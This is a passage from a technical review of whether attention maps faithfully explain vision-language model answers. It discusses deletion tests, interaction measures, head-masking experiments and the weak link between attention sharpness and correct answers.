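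An attention map can correctly highlight something that is sufficient for the model's prediction and still fail the deletion test. Suppose a meme's text and picture are each enough for a classifier to call it hateful. If the map highlights the offensive part of the picture, deleting that part doesn't change the prediction, because the text is still enough.

Ky and colleagues argue that this happens often in VLMs, and they use it to explain the tennis-racket example. The opposite procedure, an insertion test, doesn't solve the problem. It starts with a blank picture and restores the highest-ranked patches first, so a good map should raise the model's confidence quickly. But if the text alone already makes the model fully confident, every map gets a perfect score, including a random one.

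They therefore measure how much the picture and the text achieve only in combination. If $v$ is the model's output when it sees only the inputs named in brackets, the interaction is

$$v(\text{both})-v(\text{image})-v(\text{text})+v(\text{neither})$$

The table works this out for four imaginary memes that a classifier flags with certainty.

| What makes the classifier flag the meme | Both | Image | Text | Neither | Interaction |
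|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the combination | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either part is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| The text alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each part adds half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

For the skunk meme used earlier to explain Shapley values, the interaction is $0.9-0.2-0.3+0.1=0.5$, the part of the effect that appeared only when both inputs were visible. Miyanishi and Nguyen's measure for memes has the same structure without the fourth term. With that term, a classifier that always answers 0.5 has an interaction of zero, as it should.

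Deleting the whole picture means going from the "both" column to the "text" column. The output falls from 1 to 0 for the meme that needs the combination, but stays at 1 when either part is enough and when the text alone decides. When the text alone decides, the classifier doesn't use the picture, so a map that highlights it is wrong. Deleting only the picture can't distinguish this case from the one where either part is enough. Distinguishing them also requires testing the picture without the text.

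This also weakens the argument from the tennis racket. Ky and colleagues call the human-drawn box a perfect explanation that the test unfairly penalises. That is true only if the model could have used the racket. If it would have output "yes" for any picture, the penalty was fair.

Real inputs have many patches and words. The interaction of patch $i$ with word $j$ then depends on which other inputs are visible, and the Shapley interaction index averages over all the possibilities:

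$$\Phi_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

The symbols mean the same as in the Shapley value formula, and the players are the $n$ patches and words. Exact computation is again infeasible for a modern VLM.

Ky and colleagues approximate it with a joint deletion test. They remove the share $k$ of the patches and words that a method ranks highest and compute

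$$s(k)=f(\text{neither part})-f(\text{text part})-f(\text{image part})+f(\text{both parts})$$

where $f$ is the model's confidence when it keeps the named part of the highly ranked inputs, along with everything ranked lower. They average $s(k)$ over different values of $k$, do the same for an insertion test, and take the mean of the two. On 200 examples, the result had a rank correlation of 0.92 with an interaction index computed on grouped inputs, and it took 11 seconds per example instead of 281.

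However, when the picture and the text are redundant, this score ranks a correct map below an irrelevant one. Suppose a method picks out exactly the patches and words that matter, and either set is enough for the verdict. Removing both sets lowers the output to 0, while removing either one leaves it at 1, so $s=0-1-1+1=-1$. A method that picks irrelevant inputs gets a higher score, $1-1-1+1=0$. Maps score well when they find patches and words that work together, so the score is best suited to questions that need both the picture and the text. Ky and colleagues did choose three benchmarks designed to be hard to answer from the text alone.

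They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3.5-2B. The table gives average scores over all models and benchmarks, with the standard deviation across examples.

| Method | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.102 | 0.13 |
| Attention rollout | 0.101 | 0.14 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.099 | 0.13 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.089 | 0.12 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.081 | 0.11 |
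| TAM | 0.081 | 0.11 |
| Random | 0.073 | 0.10 |

Even a random ranking gets a positive score, partly because every method eventually removes the whole input. The three top-scoring methods all work with the attention layers, and they beat LLaVA-CAM and TAM, two methods designed for VLMs. Ky and colleagues suggest that the VLM methods act too much like object detectors, highlighting what stands out in the picture whether or not the model combined it with the question.

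After adjusting for model, benchmark and example, AttnLRP's advantage over random was 0.029 and rollout's was 0.028. Both advantages are statistically reliable, but scores for single examples vary by several times these amounts, so the averages are a weak guide to the quality of the map for a particular picture. The study didn't include plain attention weights, and AttnLRP doesn't produce attention maps, so the favourable evidence for attention weights without gradients comes from rollout alone.

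Rollout's success seems to contradict *AnswerMap*, where rollout did about as well as random cells and TAM did far better. However, *AnswerMap* deleted only parts of the picture, so a method could do well by finding the right region, while the joint score also depends on how a method ranks the words of the question. Rollout might score well partly because it ranks the words well, and TAM might find the right regions but lose points on the words.

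Ky and colleagues' own data fit this explanation. They ranked the methods by how well each did when only the picture changed, and again by how well each did when only the text changed. The two rankings showed almost no correlation (Kendall's τ = −0.06). They see this as proof that single-modality tests are unreliable, but it could also mean that methods that are good at ranking patches are often bad at ranking words. With only nine methods, the correlation is also imprecise.

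A simpler way to deal with redundancy is to check beforehand which answers need the picture. *AnswerMap* did this by removing the whole picture. Of the TextVQA answers that changed without the picture, 57.4% also changed when the researchers deleted only the region that *AnswerMap*'s own method highlighted. Of the answers that stayed the same without the picture, 22.0% changed when they deleted that region, which is odd because it covered only an eighth of the picture. Perhaps the model guesses well from the question alone, but reads the wrong sign when the right one is missing. A changed answer can therefore mean either that the model lost its evidence or that the damaged picture misled it.

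The picture itself can also contain redundant evidence, such as two skunks when either would be enough to answer the question. *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found, according to the summary in *AnswerMap*, that the faithfulness of attention varies from input to input and that often no single attended region was necessary for the answer. In those cases, deleting one region at a time would make every region look unimportant, so a fair test would also have to delete several together.

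### Attention trained to find the evidence

The deletion result most favourable to attention maps comes from a VLM with a visual grounder, a component trained to find the image regions needed for an answer. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) tested the model on V\* Bench, which asks about small details in large photographs. The model's accuracy was 83.8%. Masking random regions lowered it to 77.7%, while masking the same number of regions chosen by the grounder's attention lowered it to 36.5%.

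To compare these drops with *AnswerMap*, we can express them as shares of the initially correct answers. At least 56% of those answers became wrong when the grounder's regions were missing, and at least 7% did with random masking. The random figure is close to the 8.2% for TextVQA, but the attention figure is about three times the 18.8% there.

Training probably explains part of the gap, because ordinary attention heads were never trained to produce a map of the evidence. The benchmark must also have widened it. If the answer depends on one small object, deleting a highlighted region that covers the object removes everything the model needs, while random masks will usually miss it. Deleting a hand-drawn box around the object would presumably work just as well. The test is good evidence that the answers depended on the highlighted regions, but the information may have reached the output without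 passing through the grounder.

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, used training to bring a map and a model's decisions closer together. They worked with image classifiers and with agents that play a video game. Their "attention" is Grad-CAM, a heat map computed from gradients and a layer's features, so the results don't directly concern attention weights. During training, they added a penalty to the usual loss:

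$$\lambda(\beta-\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average brightness of the map inside a human-checked outline of the object, $\beta$ is the average brightness outside it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A map with 0.6 inside and 0.2 outside contributes $-0.4\lambda$, and swapping the values gives $+0.4\lambda$, so training favours maps that are brighter inside the outline than outside it.

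For comparison, Hundal and colleagues trained the same classifiers with rougher outlines produced by CLIP. When they removed pixels in order of brightness, the area under the confidence curve was 39% smaller with the precise outlines. When they restored pixels in that order, it was 35.3% larger. Accuracy was about the same. These results suggest that researchers can make a map more faithful without making the classifier less accurate. But the curves come from differently trained classifiers, and one whose confidence falls faster may be more sensitive to missing pixels in general. Removing random pixels from the images given to each classifier would distinguish between the two explanations.

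Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026) report a favourable result for ordinary attention in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*. They studied models that read charts, summed the attention from each answer token to the visual tokens across all heads and layers, and report that a deletion test validated the resulting maps. They state this in the abstract without figures, so it is weak evidence until we know the size of the effect and how it compares with random deletion. A positive result would be plausible, though, because the answer to a question about a chart, like one about a photograph of a sign, often depends on one small area, such as a label or bar.

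### Switching off heads instead of hiding the picture

Deleting image regions can't show whether the model depended on the attention heads that produced the map. To test this, researchers leave the image intact and switch off the heads. Park and colleagues did this in eleven VLMs after finding that localisation heads mattered less than a different set, which they call visual retrieval heads.

The researchers ranked heads by how much attention the model's output tokens gave to the box annotators had drawn around the described object. Masking the top 20, around 2% of all heads, reduced accuracy at locating objects by up to 80 percentage points, while masking 20 random heads had little effect. The models still wrote boxes in the correct format but put them in the wrong place, so the masking hadn't simply broken the models.

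The same heads mattered for ordinary questions, although the researchers had selected them using a task that requires coordinates. The table gives Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on five of the seven benchmarks they used.

| Benchmark | All heads | 20 random heads masked | 20 retrieval heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object attributes (VAW) | 74.8% | 74.3% | 51.0% |
| Spatial reasoning (Spatial457) | 78.2% | 76.4% | 36.9% |
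| Counting (CountBenchQA) | 88.4% | 89.6% | 74.5% |
| Visual mathematics (MathVista) | 66.5% | 69.4% | 43.0% |
| Mixed visual questions (MMStar) | 63.0% | 63.3% | 47.7% |

This is much stronger evidence than a matching map, because it shows that the models' answers depend on heads that attend to the right region. Masking the heads did less damage when Park and colleagues selected them by the attention from the prompt's tokens instead of the output's. How they combined the weights within the box or across examples made little difference. Anyone who draws an attention map for a VLM should therefore probably start from the answer's tokens.

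However, masking a head removes everything it contributes, including what it takes from the text. The experiment shows that the heads are necessary on average, but not that the brightest region on their map decided a particular answer. Park and colleagues acknowledge that attention shows where the heads get visual evidence but not what information they take from it. One could connect the two kinds of experiment by drawing the map from these 20 heads alone, deleting the region it highlights and asking the question again.

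### What separates the good results from the bad ones

The effect of deleting highlighted cells depends heavily on the task. In *AnswerMap*, the same model, layer and number of cells gave a result well above chance on TextVQA and no better than chance on GQA. A name on a sign occupies a few cells, and covering them removes the answer. Many GQA questions concern large objects or whole scenes, so covering an eighth of the picture still leaves enough evidence to answer them. Even the best method changed only 22.4% of the GQA answers. The share of the picture deleted matters for the same reason. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) masked the top 30% of patches in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, and accuracy fell by 8.2 to 11.3 points.

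The results also depend on which weights go into the map. Averaging over a layer mixes the few heads that retrieve visual evidence with many that do something else, and attention sinks can take up several of the eight highlighted cells. Weighting by gradients reduces both problems. This may be why deleting the cells highlighted by the gradient-weighted map changed about twice as many answers as plain attention did on TextVQA, and over five times as many as the selected layer did on GQA.

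Results for attention trained to mark the evidence don't carry over to models without such training. The drop of 47.3 points supports trusting that particular grounder on questions about small details. It provides little information about maps extracted from LLaVA or VisualBERT, whose training didn't encourage the attention weights to mark the evidence.

Nobody has yet masked the boxes that VisualBERT's attention linked to a slur. The benign confounders could make that test fairer by identifying memes where replacing the picture changes the classifier's prediction. For those memes, the text alone wasn't enough to determine the prediction, so if masking the boxes leaves it unchanged, redundancy between picture and text can't be the explanation.

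## Whether looking at the right region goes with a right answer

When a VLM is asked whether a picture contains a chair, its attention map may show a single bright spot on the chair or a blur. In tests on small open models, the sharpness of the map had almost no relation to whether the answer was right, and models sometimes attended to the right region and still answered wrongly. These results count against using maps to judge answers, though they don't show that the maps are unfaithful.

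### Sharp maps and correct answers

Mann and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For each layer, they averaged the attention from the answer's tokens to the image patches over all heads, and scaled the result so that the patches' shares $m_s$ sum to 1. They then computed the spatial entropy

$$H=-\sum_s m_s\log m_s$$

This version uses single patches, unlike the measure that Kang and colleagues used to find localisation heads. It is 0 if one patch gets all the attention and $\log 576\approx 6.4$ if LLaVA spreads its attention evenly over 576 patches. They also kept the patches that made up the top 30% of the attention, counted the groups of adjacent patches, and subtracted one, so a map with one group scores 0.

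Across 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of extra clusters. The 95% confidence intervals rule out correlations stronger than 0.05 in either direction. The total matches the sum of 1,000 questions from POPE (which asks whether an object is in a picture), 90 open-ended questions, and 2,000 questions about counting and spatial relations. Pooling such different tasks could hide opposite relations that cancel out, but the two measures were just as uninformative on POPE alone. There, their AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones was between 0.501 and 0.505 for all three models, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

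Neither measure depends on where the attention goes. A map has an entropy of 0 and no extra clusters whether all its weight is on the skunk or on one patch of lawn. The correlations show that sharpness is a poor sign of a correct answer, but not whether attention to the right region is a better one.

Mann and colleagues' examples give more evidence about placement. In about 15% of 100 wrong answers by LLaVA, the attention formed one tight cluster on the relevant object. In one case, the model attended only to a chair and answered "no" when asked whether there was a chair. But we would also need to know how often correct answers had such a cluster. If the share was also 15%, good placement would not help predict correctness, but if it was 60%, placement would be quite informative. Mann and colleagues report only that about 22% of correct answers came with scattered attention, mostly on questions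 that have no single right region because they concern a whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day.

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, describes another case. Given an image of a red-collared dog on a surfboard, PaliGemma answered that the dog wasn't wearing a collar. Its attention to the dog had an entropy of only 0.321, about what it would be if one patch had 90% of the attention and another had the rest. But the model gave its answer a probability of only 54.6%, so its output already showed uncertainty. A case with three baseball players is more worrying, because LLaVA answered "four" with a probability of 92% even though its attention map had three separate clusters.

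### What a trained probe can find

Entropy and cluster counts might miss information that a trained classifier could find. Mann and colleagues first trained a classifier on 11 summary features of the attention, and it predicted correctness with 52% to 55% accuracy, close to guessing. They then trained a small neural network on LLaVA's complete maps from all 32 layers (18,432 numbers per question), and it reached an AUROC of 0.725 on POPE. Attention therefore contains some information about correctness, but a person could not easily see it on a heat map.

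A probe trained on LLaVA's hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer, reached 0.956 with the best layer. The gap between this probe and the attention probe may be smaller than it looks, because the attention probe had far more inputs and, if it used the same split of POPE's 1,000 questions as the other probes, only about 600 examples to learn from. A linear probe on the last layer's hidden states reached only 0.620, yet the researchers recommend starting with layer 31, the last layer when counting from 0. One of their papers describes the stronger type of probe as linear and the other as a small neural network, which might explain the difference.

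The two papers report the same experiments, so they don't confirm each other. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* also gives identical probe scores for POPE and for the 90 open-ended questions in all three models (0.956, 0.738 and 0.971), which looks like a copying error. The advantage of hidden states is plausible, but 0.956 needs independent confirmation. The advantage also doesn't hold on two other sets of questions, where PaliGemma's own confidence predicted correctness better than the probe did (0.892 against 0.795, and 0.859 against 0.806). A probe can help someone decide whether to trust an answer, but it doesn't show which part of the picture the answer came from.

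Mann and colleagues also masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, and LLaVA lost 8.2 points of accuracy and PaliGemma 11.3. They concluded that attention is causally necessary even though its sharpness doesn't predict correctness. They used random controls when they switched off neurons, but they report no result for masking a random 30% of patches, so some of the loss could come from covering nearly a third of the picture.

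### Attention to the evidence before a wrong answer

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six VLMs on questions about documents, receipts, infographics and text in photographs. People had drawn boxes around the evidence, and any image patch that overlapped a box counted as evidence. The models' deeper layers gave these patches more attention on average than other patches, even when the model answered wrongly.

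The finding by Liu and colleagues shows that a model can attend to the evidence and still answer wrongly. But their figures are averages over many questions, and they don't report the share of wrong answers in which this happened. If evidence patches got three times as much attention as other patches in half of the wrong answers and an equal amount in the rest, the average would still be twice as much.

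They also measured how well attention locates the evidence, using the AUROC for distinguishing evidence patches from other patches. For the last column of the table, they chose the best 10% of each model's layers using 100 annotated examples. The values are averages over four datasets.

| Model | All layers | First half | Second half | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7B | 75.9% | 68.2% | 78.0% | 83.6% |
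| LLaVA, 13B | 76.3% | 73.1% | 76.9% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 68.5% | 59.4% | 79.5% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 57.0% | 51.3% | 67.6% | 79.1% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 59.5% | 56.5% | 65.9% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 61.8% | 55.4% | 68.1% | 81.2% |

In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, an attention map averaged over all layers locates the evidence only slightly better than chance, while a few well-chosen layers locate it fairly well. The best layers were near the middle in LLaVA and closer to the output in Qwen, so layers chosen for one model family may not work for another.

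### What the gain from highlighting shows

Liu and colleagues then used these maps to change the picture. Their method runs the model once on the original picture and question, and averages the attention in the selected layers. It replaces isolated bright patches, some of which may be attention sinks, with the average of their neighbours, and smooths the result. If $e$ is the resulting value at a pixel, scaled from 0 to 1, the new brightness is

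$$\big(\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,e\big)\times\text{old brightness},\qquad \alpha=0.5$$

Pixels with the highest attention keep their brightness, and those with the lowest lose half of it. The model then answers the question using the altered picture.

The share of exactly correct answers rose in all eight models tested, by 5.67 points on average. This supports using attention to locate evidence. If the maps had mostly marked irrelevant regions, the method would have darkened the text containing the answer, and accuracy should have fallen. The gain also supports the claim that models can find the evidence and still fail to use it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 73.4% to 78.4%, so at least 18% of its wrong answers became right. For many of those questions, the map had presumably marked the right region just before the model would have given a wrong answer.

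Part of the gain may come from the prompt used with the altered pictures, which told the model to use only words from the picture. That instruction alone could raise the score on tasks where the answer must match the printed text exactly. Liu and colleagues found that telling models to focus on the relevant evidence had almost no effect, but that prompt didn't limit them to words from the picture. They also don't report a control with randomly placed highlights. In the closest ablation, skipping the selection of layers lowered the score from 73.4% to 71.0%. If the prompt stayed the same, better placement must account for that difference.

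Four of the eight models didn't use their own attention. Extracting it from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models took too much memory, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced their highlights. The largest gain, 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, therefore shows that Qwen's attention identified useful regions, not that LLaVA's did. The four models that used their own attention gained 5.5 points on average, so the overall result doesn't depend on the models that used Qwen's.

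### Evidence that wrong answers come with worse attention

Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, found a difference in the opposite direction. They counted every attention weight of at least 0.1 from one image patch to another as a link. For 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to POPE questions, they calculated the share of links that touched the object asked about, which annotators had marked with boxes. This share averaged 13.1% for correct answers and 4.2% for wrong ones. They interpret this as attention going to the wrong places when the model fails.

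A simpler explanation is that the links between patches may just reflect how prominent the object is. In the models that Xi and colleagues describe, the image comes before the question, so the patches can't draw on the question, and the links can't show whether the model looked for the object it was asked about. If links joined random pairs of patches, 13.1% would touch an object covering 6.8% of the picture, and 4.2% would touch one covering 2.1%. Larger objects are also easier to recognise. POPE also asks about objects that aren't in the picture and so have no box, and Xi and colleagues don't explain how they handled those questions. Comparing right and wrong answers about objects of the same size would be more informative.

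In another experiment, random noise replaced the attention scores in selected heads and layers. The table gives average accuracy on VMC-Bench, a collection of multiple-choice questions about images.

| Model | Unchanged | Noise in selected heads | Noise in all heads of the selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.3% | 74.8% | 71.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.7% | 50.7% | 47.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 66.8% | 67.8% | 30.1% |

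Xi and colleagues conclude that much of the attention to images is redundant. That holds for the heads they selected, but they chose them partly by their results on the same benchmark, so the small gains may be due to selection. Adding noise to all heads in LLaVA-OneVision more than halved accuracy. The layer also mattered, as adding noise to layers 2 to 13 of LLaVA-1.5 reduced accuracy to 30.5%.

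This may help explain why sharpness predicted so little. If the answer doesn't depend on a head's exact weights, that head can make an averaged map look sharp or blurred without affecting the answer.

### A faithful map of a wrong answer

Attention to the right region doesn't guarantee a right answer, because the model still has to interpret what is there. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, such as by adding a third leg to a bird or a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo. Five leading VLMs of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, counted correctly in all the original pictures but in only 17.05% of cases in the altered ones. For birds with an extra leg, accuracy was 1.01%. Across all tasks, 75.70% of the answers matched the familiar fact.

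A model that counts three legs and a model that answers "two" from memory could both attend to the legs, and their attention maps might look the same. The background also contributed to the mistakes, since accuracy rose by 21.09 points when Vo and colleagues masked it. If a shoe makes a model answer "three stripes" without counting, a faithful map of that answer should highlight the shoe, and it would look worse than an unfaithful map that highlighted only the stripes.

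A map's faithfulness can therefore vary independently of the answer's correctness. Suppose that deleting the brightest region always changes a model's answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. The maps would do as well as possible in a deletion test and still have no correlation with correctness. Similarly, in the false positives on memes, the map could accurately show that the classifier relied on the woman, even though its verdict was wrong. A strong correlation wouldn't prove faithfulness either. A large, isolated object tends to be easy to recognise and could also produce a compact map, even if the model based its answer on another part of the picture.

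A sharp attention map isn't a good reason to trust an answer, at least in models like the three that Mann and colleagues tested. A model can also attend to the right region and still answer wrongly, so a developer who wants to correct such mistakes may have to examine how the model reads or counts what is there.

To test whether the attention map for a wrong answer is faithful, an experiment has to track changes in the answer rather than in accuracy. If masking the legs changes the answer from "two" to "four" and both are wrong, the answer depended on the legs, but accuracy stays the same. Mann and colleagues' masking experiment measured only accuracy, so it would have missed such changes.
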